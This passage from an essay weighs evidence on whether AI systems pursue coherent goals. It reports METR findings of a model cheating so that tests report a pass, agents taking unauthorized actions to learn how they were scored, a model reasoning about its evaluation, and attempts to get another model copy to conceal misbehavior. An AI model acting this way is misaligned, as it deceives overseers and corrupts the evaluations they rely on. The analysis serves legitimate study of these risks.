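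Optimization power always depends on a preference ordering. The model behaved the same way in all three rows. Cheating is a good way to get the test to report a pass, but it is a failure if the best outcome is a working program written within the rules. The model's capability can therefore only be stated relative to a goal. Someone who wants to use the model for work should care about the lower figure, while someone who worries about what it could achieve by any means should pay some attention to the higher one.

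The cheating also helps distinguish between motives that would produce the same good behavior in the case of the AI trained to paint a barn. Here, doing what the task's author wanted and getting the test to report success required different behavior, and the model often did the second. That fits Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that training can instill a stand-in for the intended goal. It also fits Barnett and colleagues' view, since students and employees game the tests that decide their grades and bonuses. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate doesn't depend on the model alone.

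AI agents also took unauthorized actions outside their tests in 2026. In one case, METR's investigators concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored. That aim is narrow and mundane compared with taking over the world, but it still differs from what people wanted.

### From these models to a superhuman one

Results from trained models are most useful for refuting claims that something *must* happen. GPT-4o is a counterexample, at least at its level of ability, to the claim that a capable system must act on a single consistent goal, and GPT-5.6 Sol is a counterexample to the claim that training always produces the intended behavior. Claims about what would "almost certainly" happen with a machine far beyond human ability are harder to test this way, because that requires extending a trend far past the data.

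Hägele and colleagues found that the effect of a model's size on its consistency differed between easy and hard questions, so it is uncertain how the trend applies to the superhuman machine Muehlhauser fears. Difficulty depends on who is answering, and such a machine would find most of today's hardest questions easy. To apply the trend, you would have to know how hard it would be for the machine to get its way against human opposition. If it were easy, the same data would suggest consistent behavior.

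Their experiments also provide little evidence about training toward the wrong target, because the researchers chose tasks with clear right answers and believe the models had been trained toward those answers. If the target were wrong, they expect the resulting bias would come to dominate as models became more capable, since other kinds of error would shrink toward zero. This prediction is quite close to Muehlhauser's, even though their experiments are the leading evidence for the hot mess theory.

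These studies provide even less evidence about Goertzel's claim that machines will outgrow their goals, because none of the models could rewrite itself. We can't tell from them whether inconsistent survey answers mean a model is developing new goals, or whether a stable ranking of kayaks and horses would survive years of self-modification.

A more capable model may also recognize a test and behave differently in it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the environment it was being evaluated in, and OpenAI told METR of incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR nevertheless found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehavior was so easy to see, because a tendency to seek power would probably have shown up too. (OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

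Good behavior is also hard to interpret. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave. It doesn't think a traditional evaluation before release is enough to determine which has happened, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.
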